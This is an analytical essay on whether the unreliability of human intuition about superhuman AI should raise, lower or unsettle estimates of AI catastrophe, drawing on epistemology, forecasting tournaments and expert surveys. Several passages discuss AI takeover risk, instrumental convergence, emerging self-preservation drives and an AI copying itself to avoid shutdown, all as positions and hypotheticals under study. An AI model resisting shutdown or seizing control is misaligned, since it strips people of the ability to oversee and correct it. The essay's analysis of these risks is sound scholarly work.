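# Whether unreliable intuition about superhuman AI favors alarm, reassurance or agnosticism

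## Intuition, its limits, and the argument that superhuman AI lies beyond them

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued for years over whether very capable AI could destroy humanity or take control of the future from humans. Much of the disagreement is about plausibility. Some people find the idea absurd when they first hear it, and others find it close to obvious. One common reply is that neither reaction is reliable, because human judgment developed through experience with people, animals and ordinary machines, and we have no experience with anything far more capable than ourselves. Even if that reply is correct, it is unclear whether people should worry more about AI, worry less, or give up on having a settled view.

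In this debate, an intuition is a judgment that something is plausible or absurd, reached without working through explicit reasons. Philosophers disagree about what intuitions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) covers views on which an intuition is simply an opinion, a belief that the person did not consciously infer from another belief, or a distinct experience of something seeming true. Intuitions also resist correction, as optical illusions do. Two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they match, and a person can work through an argument about AI, find no fault in it, and still feel that the conclusion is ridiculous.

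Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls roughly the same thing superintelligence. Brundage (2015), a review of Bostrom's book Superintelligence, describes it as a system vastly beyond human intelligence in virtually all areas. Catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Bostrom argued that catastrophe is the likely default if people build superintelligence without great care.

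### Rejecting an argument by its conclusion

A shopper adds up a dozen groceries on a phone and gets $4,000. The shopper can be sure that at least one price was entered wrong, even before finding out which one, because the total would be $4,000 if every entry were correct, and it isn't. Philosophers call this the Moorean shift, which means rejecting a premise because the conclusion is less believable than the premise's denial. It is named after G. E. Moore, who told sceptics about the external world that he was surer of having hands than of any premise in their arguments. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, explains that from "if A, then B" one person may argue "A, so B" and another "not B, so not A". Both inferences are valid, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to draw.

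Credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1, make the constraint more exact. The conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as probable as all its premises being true together. If someone gives catastrophe a credence of 0.01 and accepts that three premises would jointly guarantee it, they can give the three together a credence of at most 0.01. Their doubts about the separate premises must then add up to at least 0.99, so at least one premise gets a credence of 0.67 or lower. The arithmetic does not show which premise is weak, or whether the person should lower their credence in the premises or raise the 0.01.

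People have dismissed AI catastrophe in roughly this way for a long time. The economist Bryan Caplan included it in a list of disasters he thought unlikely, and Caplan (2016) then published a challenge from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that intelligence can serve almost any goal, that very different goals lead an AI to seek the same things, such as resources, and that AI may gain capability very quickly. He asked Caplan where he stopped agreeing. The following year Caplan (2017) called the worry "fanciful" and bet against it, paying Yudkowsky $100 in exchange for $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Such a bet requires only a low enough credence in the conclusion.

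The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the move more openly in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He lays out six premises behind Bostrom's argument, from the existence of thinking minds to an AI that redesigns itself, and grants that some are easy to accept. Then he imagines visitors in funny robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO will arrive in two years. Cegłowski thinks a listener who cannot refute them should still distrust them, because everything in ordinary experience points to a cult. He also attacks the premises, arguing that complex minds probably have complex motives and that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. The move is therefore only part of his case, though it may be the part that spreads most easily. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still sharing the talk with readers this June.

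The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to Cegłowski in 2017. It conceded that an idea's seeming crankish is evidence against it, but argued that this evidence loses most of its weight once a person has heard the arguments. That seems right about superficial signs such as robes and beads, but it is less convincing against Moore, who had heard the sceptics' arguments and was still sure he had hands.

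Whether the Moorean shift is reasonable therefore depends on where the confidence that the conclusion is false comes from. Gwern warns that the shift can license fanaticism, since anyone sufficiently sure of a belief can use it to reject any evidence against that belief. He also quotes the writer Gary Drescher on the difference between countering an argument (giving reasons for the opposite conclusion) and invalidating it (finding the step that fails). The Moorean shift only counters an argument. The shopper can reasonably stop there, having bought groceries many times and knowing roughly what they cost, but nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI.

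### The domain argument

That last thought is the core of what can be called the domain argument:

1. Intuition is reliable only on the kinds of case that shaped it.
2. Superhuman AI is not such a case, because people, animals and ordinary machines shaped human intuition.
3. Where intuition is not reliable, it deserves little weight.

Conclusion: intuition about superhuman AI deserves little weight.

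The best support for premise 1 comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein much of his studying experts whose intuitions work. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that provides the answer. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and a real opportunity to learn them. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive. Experts making long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, and in Philip Tetlock's long study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A fire crew skilled at house fires fails the second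 when it faces a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the building's heat shielding.

People who lack the skill often don't know they lack it. Kahneman and Klein report that people have no internal sign to distinguish a sound intuition from an unsound one, and that confidence is a poor guide. One of their examples is a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Around half the students at top universities answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. A strong feeling that AI catastrophe is absurd, or that it is inevitable, is therefore little evidence of whether the person who has it is good at such judgments. Superhuman AI also falls far short of the second condition, because no one has made a series of judgments about such systems and seen how they turned out.

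Still, premise 1 goes further than the psychology supports. Kahneman and Klein hold that intuitions are less trustworthy without relevant experience behind them. That doesn't make them worthless, since they come from rules of thumb that often work. The "only" in the premise is therefore too strong if taken literally. A more careful version would be that intuition has no track record to support it outside areas where people have relevant experience.

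Premise 2 depends on what counts as the same kind of case. Yudkowsky gave a version of the premise in his 2016 reply to Caplan, who had pointed to how well things had gone for humanity so far. Yudkowsky answered that all of that happened with human brains, and that a statistical pattern in one barrel of billiard balls may not hold for balls from another. But it is not obvious that superhuman AI is a wholly different kind of case. It would be a machine, and it might well have learned from human writing and work inside human institutions, so some of what people know about machines and institutions could carry over.

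Some of what makes superhuman AI unfamiliar is already here. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 major open problems. The AI had solved under a tenth of the problems it received, yet the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged the solutions to be more progress in theoretical computer science in a day than in the previous three decades. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the mathematician Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

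Fortnow is an example of an expert whose intuition failed at the edge of its domain. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from being able to take one of his papers, fill in the details of the informal proofs and verify them. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, admits that he did not imagine AI finding the proofs themselves within five years. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with genuine expertise that includes mathematicians, but Fortnow's mistake was about what a new kind of system could do with mathematics, not about mathematics itself. He writes that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, and in the same sentence predicts that it will not come up with the techniques to settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. This suggests that the habit of predicting is hard to drop, though one man's forecast about capability has no direct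 bearing on danger.

Premise 3 is the least controversial, but it is easy to read too much into it. Giving an intuition little weight is different from believing its opposite. Intuition can be worse than useless in some settings. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so infected the patients he had picked out. Anyone arguing that intuitions about AI mislead in a particular direction would need to find a mechanism like the unwashed hands, and the domain argument does not provide one. That argument may also extend too far and undermine most judgments about the long-run future.

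### Yudkowsky on absurdity

Yudkowsky had published an early form of this reasoning in his September 2007 essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating highly untypical situations as impossible. The *Absurdity Heuristic* reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, describes the habit as normally very useful because it screens out nonsense. Yudkowsky agreed that most objects do not fall upward, but he wanted to identify when the habit misleads, and he named three such circumstances.

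In the first case, a person knows the underlying laws. A rising object seems absurd to someone who has only seen things fall, but a person who can calculate how a helium balloon should behave ought to trust the calculation, even if the result looks odd. Whether any comparable calculation exists for superhuman AI is a separate dispute. The second case is similar, but the person has some other kind of abstract information. Yudkowsky's example was people rejecting studies that, as he read them, showed no net effect on health from extra medical spending, because they take it as obvious that medicine cures. In the third case, the heuristic fails because surface patterns do not stay stable over the period in question. He thought this was true of the future over intervals of about fifty years.

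Only the third case is the domain argument. In the first two, people have better information and should prefer it, which hardly anyone disputes. The third applies even when they have nothing better. Yudkowsky concluded from it that, over the last few centuries, forecasters who relied on absurdity would have done better to say "I don't know". He put the point in terms of maximum entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities. He still thought some things were impossible, and noted that no event of the twentieth century had broken the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One reader objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists saved the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

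A more damaging reply, also from the comments, was that things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened are a selected sample. A fair test would also have to include the absurd predictions that came to nothing, but nobody keeps a list of those. The same reader recalled a list of forecasts from 1900, of which perhaps half had turned out right or nearly right.

Suppose a forecaster calls ten claims absurd, gives each a probability of 1 in 100, and one of them comes true. The forecaster gave that exact run of outcomes a probability of about 0.9%. Someone who answered "I don't know" and gave every claim even odds gave it about 0.1%, so the forecaster did better despite being wrong about one claim in ten. If "absurd" means 1 in 1,000, the two do about equally well, and if it means 1 in 10,000, the forecaster does worse by a factor of roughly ten. Someone who gave every claim a probability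 of 1 in 10 would have done better than all of them. On these made-up numbers, Yudkowsky's verdict holds only against people who use "absurd" to mean a probability below about 1 in 1,000.

So a sense of absurdity can be a reasonable ground for a low credence but a bad ground for a minuscule one. Where to draw the line in practice is still unsettled. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* looks for a rule in Yudkowsky's cases and rejects one option, trusting your gut until somebody else objects, as "a coward's way out."

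### Three verdicts, two questions

The conclusion of the domain argument does not mention catastrophe, and people draw three different verdicts from it.

Alarm is the view that distrusting intuition should leave people more worried. On this view, the arguments for catastrophe are reasonably good, and people resisted them mainly because the conclusion felt impossible, a feeling that no longer counts as evidence. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are the most prominent alarmists, though they rest their case on the arguments themselves rather than on distrust of intuition. A reviewer of their book, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, wanted to call its premises fatally flawed and could not, but complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had done too little to defend some of them.

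The case for reassurance is that if nobody can reliably picture superhuman AI, vivid stories about what it would do are also weak evidence, and people should base their expectations on what usually happens with new technology. Agnostics hold that neither side has justified its confidence, and that the right response is a wide range of credences or no definite credence.

Each verdict can be about what to believe or what to do, and writers on all sides mix the two. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson's attack on the same book, is unusual in keeping them separate. Chilson objects to the "medicine", a worldwide ban on AI research under military enforcement, because it would put society on a permanent wartime footing. He objects separately to the "diagnosis" because, he argues, Yudkowsky and Soares build the danger into their definition of intelligence by including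 steering the world in it. His objection to the ban could hold even if catastrophe were likely, and some precautions could be justified even if he is right about the diagnosis. Someone who gives catastrophe a 2% chance might want outside inspectors in every AI laboratory, while someone who gives it a 50% chance might oppose a ban because they expect it to push the work into secret military programs.

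## The symmetry objection: doubt about intuition weakens both confident forecasts

People usually apply the domain argument to other people's intuitions. Those who fear superhuman AI use it against people who find catastrophe absurd, and those who are relaxed about AI use it against people who find a takeover obvious. According to the symmetry objection, both uses are equally good, so the argument weakens confident forecasts of catastrophe as much as confident forecasts of safety. If so, the argument can lower everyone's confidence, but it can't show who was closer to the truth.

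The objection has four premises:

1. Intuition about superhuman AI deserves little weight.
2. This is as true of intuitions that catastrophe is likely as of intuitions that it is unlikely.
3. Confident forecasts of catastrophe and confident forecasts of safety both depend on such intuitions.
4. A forecast that loses part of its support should become less confident, unless something else makes up the loss.

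Conclusion: the domain argument weakens both confident forecasts.

Premise 1 is the conclusion of the domain argument. Premise 2 initially looks safe because the domain argument is about where intuitions come from, and people who fear AI grew up among the same people, animals and machines as everyone else. It would fail if someone showed that intuitions about AI tend to err in one particular direction. Alarmists most want to reject premise 3, since Yudkowsky and Soares base their forecast on arguments about goals and incentives. An optimist can also reject it by basing a forecast of safety on the record of earlier technologies. Premise 4 is almost trivially true, but it doesn't settle what probability a weakened forecast should give.

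The premises also support a slightly weaker conclusion than the objection's usual wording. They show that doubt about intuition weakens both forecasts, but it weakens them equally only if both depend on intuition to the same degree. Two particular people's forecasts could easily differ in that respect.

### What each side has to lose

One common reassuring intuition is that a very smart machine would be wise and would see no point in destroying anybody. It fits most people's experience that clever and knowledgeable adults are rarely murderous. A common alarming intuition is that a very smart machine would want to dominate, which fits their experience of ambitious people and of animals that fight over rank. Both intuitions attribute the motives of evolved creatures to something that did not evolve.

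Fiction influences intuition on both sides. Some people hear about an AI takeover, think of films, and dismiss the subject as science fiction. Others have absorbed so many vivid takeover stories that they can easily picture a takeover, which tends to make it feel likely. But the existence of the films is very weak evidence for or against a real takeover.

Some evidence suggests that experts' views also come in bundles like these. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent, more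 like a new species than software, and expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge. Field also cites forecasts from the two extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

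The least worried respondents in Field's survey also knew the least about AI safety research. In the whole sample, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as survival and resources. Reassurance may therefore depend more on unexamined intuition than alarm does. The evidence is thin, though, because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the other respondents about the technical side of machine learning. Someone who has built AI systems for twenty years and thinks of them as tools may have good reasons for that view without knowing the safety literature's vocabulary.

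The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller study in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly about politics and economics over a year or two. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents.

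Both are sensible generalizations, and both come from areas where, on the domain argument, we have experience, human history in one case and animals in the other. Neither is a pure intuition, because the participants could state and defend it. But extending them from mammoths or the slow pace of history to superhuman AI requires judging which cases are alike, and nobody has practice at making that judgment. At the start, the median sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

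### Removing a reason and supporting the opposite

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new evidence can defeat a reason for believing something. Rebutting evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* puts it, is a reason to believe that the original conclusion is false. Undercutting evidence is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock uses the example of an object that looks red, which is normally a reason to think it is red. If a reliable friend tells you the object is white, that is rebutting evidence. If you learn that red lamps are lighting the room, that is undercutting evidence, because a white object would look red there too. The lamps give you no reason to think the object isn't red, since red objects also look red under red light.

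The domain argument is undercutting evidence, which weakens the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. If someone thinks AI catastrophe won't happen because it seems absurd, the argument gives them less reason to trust that feeling, but no reason to think catastrophe will happen. The same applies to someone who expects a takeover because it seems obvious. Anyone who concludes that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, because human intuition about it can't be trusted is mistaking undercutting evidence for rebutting evidence, which does support the opposite belief.

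Undercutting can be partial. McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* counts reduced support for a belief as defeat, as well as a complete loss of support. You can still learn something about colors in a room with a slightly pink lamp. This fits the most careful version of the domain argument, on which intuition is a weak guide to superhuman AI but not a worthless one.

Undercutting evidence can push a belief in one direction if it removes only one of two opposing reasons. Suppose a jury hears one witness for the defence and one for the prosecution, then learns that the defence witness was asleep at the time of the crime. This isn't evidence of guilt, but it leaves the prosecution's witness unopposed, so the jurors should now think guilt more likely than before. People who argue for alarm use the domain argument in the same way, to undercut the feeling that catastrophe is absurd.

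This is a legitimate move, but both sides can make it. Someone who expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies can say that only vivid takeover stories stood against that expectation, and that these no longer count. Which side gains more depends on which arguments remain after both give up their intuitions, and on whether those arguments were really free of intuition.

### Scatter, lean and no signal

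Calling a judgment unreliable doesn't tell you how it goes wrong. If your bathroom scales sometimes read a few kilograms too high and sometimes a few too low, you should average several readings. If they always read three kilograms heavy, you should subtract three. If the readings have no relation to your weight, you should ignore them and go by whatever else you know, such as how your clothes fit.

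If intuitions about AI scatter around the truth, averaging many people's judgments helps, and anyone with an extreme view in either direction should move toward the middle. If they have no relation to the truth, everyone should drop them. Neither possibility favors alarm or reassurance. Only a bias in a known direction breaks the symmetry, because you can correct for it, as you can with scales that read heavy. If you don't know the direction, you can't tell which way to adjust.

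So rejecting premise 2 requires showing that intuition about AI leans a particular way. One method is to find a mechanism, like the typhoid physician's unwashed hands. Another is to look at the record of past judgments, which now exists for AI.

### A tournament as a test for a lean

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate, and they were asked 172 questions about threats to humanity and developments that might affect those threats. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams over four stages, with prizes for good written reasons. Because forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, the organizers scored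 forecasts for dates after 2030 partly on how well people predicted the other participants' answers.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of driving humanity to extinction, or below 5,000 people, by 2100. The median AI expert gave it 3%. For a less severe disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. For extinction by 2030, they were 0.0001% (one in a million) and 0.02%. The two groups had months to persuade each other and were offered money for doing it well, but neither materially changed the other's views.

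The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 short-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated the speed of AI progress. Four of the questions were about AI scores on three tests (competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

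The same people expected too much change in climate technology, so these errors were not part of a general habit of expecting too little. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Assuming that the world changes slowly would have helped a forecaster predict hydrogen costs, but it would have made their AI forecasts worse.

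Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was, while AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. AI proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

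This bias is known and large. Anyone whose gut feeling in 2022 was that AI would still be fairly limited in 2026 should have adjusted it upward. It is harder to say whether the same adjustment is right today, because people learn. Todd had corrected the main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. Superforecasters in a later panel have also shifted. Their most common view used to be that AI would be the technology of the decade, and is now that it will be the technology of the century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Adjusting forecasts that people have already corrected could introduce a new error.

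### Why a lean on capability is not a lean on danger

The chance of catastrophe depends on the chance that AI becomes very capable and the chance of catastrophe if it does. The tournament's record is relevant almost entirely to the first, so people who underestimated what AI could do did not necessarily underestimate how dangerous it is.

In the adversarial collaboration, both groups already expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If all the risk comes from such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive should raise a sceptic's risk estimate from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and a worried participant's from 20% to about 23%. The disagreement is almost entirely about what happens after such AI arrives, and a wrong forecast about a mathematics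 benchmark isn't evidence about that.

The tournament's participants answered a similar question in a follow-up survey. The superforecasters who took part gave a median estimate of 0.225% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which rose to 1% assuming that artificial general intelligence (defined there as cheap AI able to replace human labor, or something as transformative) exists by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters accepted that they had expected AI to advance too slowly, their median estimate would more than quadruple, but only to 1%.

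The speed of AI progress seems to matter as well. In a May and June 2026 panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. A forecaster who switches from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress has a reason to raise their estimate of this risk, perhaps fivefold if the panel is right about how speed affects it. But the panel's view of that effect is itself a judgment about unfamiliar AI, and nobody has been able to check it.

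A capability test also can't settle many of the questions the tournament's teams argued about, including whether an AI would have any incentive to harm people, whether it could reach the millions who live in remote places, and whether regulation would work. Some pointed out that AI might help with safety research. If it does, people who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its usefulness as a safeguard, and that error would partly count in favor of safety.

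The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their worry about long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had been clearly more or less worried than the rest, that would have been some evidence for alarm or reassurance. The test was weak, though, because it used only 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

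There are also hints of a bias toward alarm. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. They think this fits a search for confirming evidence, which becomes easier when there is less risk of an embarrassing public error. That explanation is plausible, but a forecast can differ from most others and still be right. Who took part also matters. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the tournament report as quoted by a reader in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement.

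The same discussion contains the best evidence that some judgments of this kind carry hardly any information. In a survey of the public, asking for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") produced estimates about a million times lower than asking for a percentage. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. It may well be, but even a much smaller effect would be large compared with the gap between 0.38% and 3%. The scatter among the participants is easier to deal with, because the median of their forecasts was substantially more accurate on the short-term questions than a typical individual was.

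Four years of surprising progress have not obviously made experts more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its current panel of experts puts the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament said 5% and 12%. The two groups are different people, so the drop may only reflect who answered. But it should at least trouble a forecaster who says that everyone's estimate of danger must rise because AI beat expectations.

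Premise 2 therefore survives for now. People tended to underestimate AI's abilities, and the evidence about danger points weakly in both directions. That could change without a catastrophe, because we will be able to check forecasts of smaller disasters first. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such events prove much more or much less common than people expected, we will learn something about whether people tend to underestimate or overestimate danger.

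### How far doubt should move a forecast

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what doubt about an argument does to the probability that the argument produces. Their subject was scientific reports that put the chance of some disaster extremely low. Such a report, they point out, gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument's being sound, the probability that we actually want is

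P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

The overall chance of disaster is a weighted average of the chance the argument gives and the chance if the argument is unsound. The weights are how much we trust the argument and how much we distrust it.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its reasoning looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, we put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so our overall estimate is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) criticizes safety assessments for particle colliders on the same grounds.

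Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also suggest estimating how far to trust an argument by multiplying the chance that the underlying theory is adequate, the chance that the model built on it is adequate, and the chance that the calculations are right. If these are 90%, 80% and 99%, the product is about 71%, which leaves a 29% chance that something is wrong even though no single part looks bad.

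One objection is that doubt could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general. They were discussing estimates so low that almost any alternative would be higher, and they add that the reverse holds for extremely high estimates, which doubt lowers. They made the remark in passing and about calculations, but it applies equally to confident forecasts about AI, including intuitive ones.

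To apply the formula to AI, we need a value for P(X|not-A), which we can call the fallback probability. This is the credence in catastrophe that remains once we set aside a given argument or intuition. As an illustration, we can set the fallback at 10% and consider two people, one who estimates the probability of catastrophe at one in a million and another who estimates it at 99%.

| Trust in the argument | A forecast of one in a million becomes | A forecast of 99% becomes |
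|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| 90% | about 1% | about 90% |
| 50% | about 5% | 54.5% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |

At 90% trust, for example, the low forecast becomes 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is almost exactly 0.01. The high forecast becomes 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.901.

Doubt about intuition moves both forecasts toward the fallback, the probability one would assign without that intuition, which need not be 50%. People sometimes argue that the chance of catastrophe must be about 50% because nobody can know what superhuman AI would do. This argument takes 50% as the fallback, a choice that needs a defence like any other. Whether the fallback should come from past cases or from a rule for total ignorance is a separate dispute.

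Doubt weakens both forecasts, but by very different amounts. A tenth of doubt multiplies the low forecast by ten thousand and reduces the high forecast by only about a tenth. In percentage points, however, the high forecast moves more, by nine points compared with one for the low forecast. Alarmists and optimists can therefore each truthfully say that doubt does more damage to the other side's confident forecast, depending on which measure they use.

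Part of this comes from the choice of numbers, because a forecast of one in a million is far more confident than one of 99%. Someone who puts catastrophe at 1% is as sure of safety as the 99% forecaster is of disaster, and at 90% trust that person moves only to 1.9%. A forecast of 99.9999% is as sure of disaster as the one-in-a-million forecast is of safety, and at 90% trust the chance of escape would have to rise from one in a million to 9%. The formula penalizes extreme confidence most, at either end.

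The rest comes from the fallback. If the fallback were one in a thousand, then at 90% trust the low forecast would rise to only about one in ten thousand, while the high one would fall to 89%, nearly the same as before. The choice of fallback therefore matters a great deal to someone confident of safety, and much less to someone confident of catastrophe, as long as trust in the argument stays high.

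Most people who have thought hard about the question aren't at either extreme, and doubt changes their forecasts less. If they give their own forecast 90% weight and a fallback probability of 10% the rest, the worried group's 20% becomes 19%, the tournament experts' 3% becomes 3.7%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1.3%. Someone already at the fallback probability doesn't have to move at all. The symmetry objection is therefore mainly a problem for people like Yampolskiy and LeCun, whose forecasts are extreme.

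More arguments for a forecast can reduce doubt about it, but only if they don't share a weakness. If two arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. The flaws in our intuitions are unlikely to be independent. A feeling that smart machines would be wise and a feeling that takeover is science fiction both come from life before superhuman AI, so if one misleads us, there is a good chance that the other does too. The same is true of a feeling that smart machines would want to dominate and a vivid picture of how they would do it.

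### A floor under very low estimates

A reasonable person's credence today should also equal the average of the credences they might justifiably hold in future, weighted by how likely each one is. Otherwise they would expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and should have changed it already.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that they will later have good reason to put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or more. They should then already put it at 0.5% or higher, because 10% of 5% is 0.5%, and the other 90% of possible futures can't bring the average below that when no credence is lower than zero. By the same reasoning, someone who holds the superforecasters' 0.38% must put the chance of such a change of mind at no more than 7.6%, and someone who holds the sceptics' 0.12% must put it at no more than 2.4%.

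That condition is quite demanding for the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Theoretical arguments mostly did not persuade them, but they said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would change their views. If they thought such demonstrations reasonably likely, and would raise their forecast to as much as 5% on seeing them, then their forecast of 0.12% was already too low. If they would have raised it only to about 0.5%, then 0.12% may have been reasonable.

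The word "justifiably" matters here because expecting to get caught up in a panic is no reason to worry now. But someone who accepts the domain argument already thinks their present feelings about superhuman AI are a poor guide, so they should find it fairly likely that better evidence will one day change their view a lot.

A matching ceiling applies to people who are sure of catastrophe. Someone who sees a 10% chance of later having good reason to put the probability of catastrophe at 50% or less can't put it above 95% today. To stay at Yampolskiy's 99%, a person has to think there is at most a 2% chance of ever learning enough to lower the estimate to 50%.

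## Whether the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would establish something we know to be false. Critics can make two charges of this kind against the domain argument. One is that every new technology lies outside past experience, so the argument would rule out judgment about all of them. The other is that people rely partly on intuition when they judge that superhuman AI lies outside past experience, so the argument may undercut its own premise. If either charge is right, the symmetry objection loses its first premise and no longer counts against confident forecasts on either side.

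### Every new technology is unfamiliar

In 1820 almost nobody had experience with railways. If intuition about anything new deserves little weight, an investor then should have ignored any intuition that boilers might burst or that passengers would pay to travel faster. That seems wrong, because both intuitions were sensible.

*But AI is Different*, an anonymous guest post on the AI Policy Takes newsletter, makes a related charge against people who fear AI. It argues that their whole case rests on the claim that AI differs in kind from everything before it. If a sceptic objects that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If a sceptic objects that neither humans nor chimps single-mindedly optimize for anything, they reply that enough intelligence will find a way. The post calls the claim self-sealing,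 because a believer can always imagine a future system different enough to escape any comparison. It also attributes to this claim the gap between well-informed people who put the risk at 1% and those who put it at 50%.

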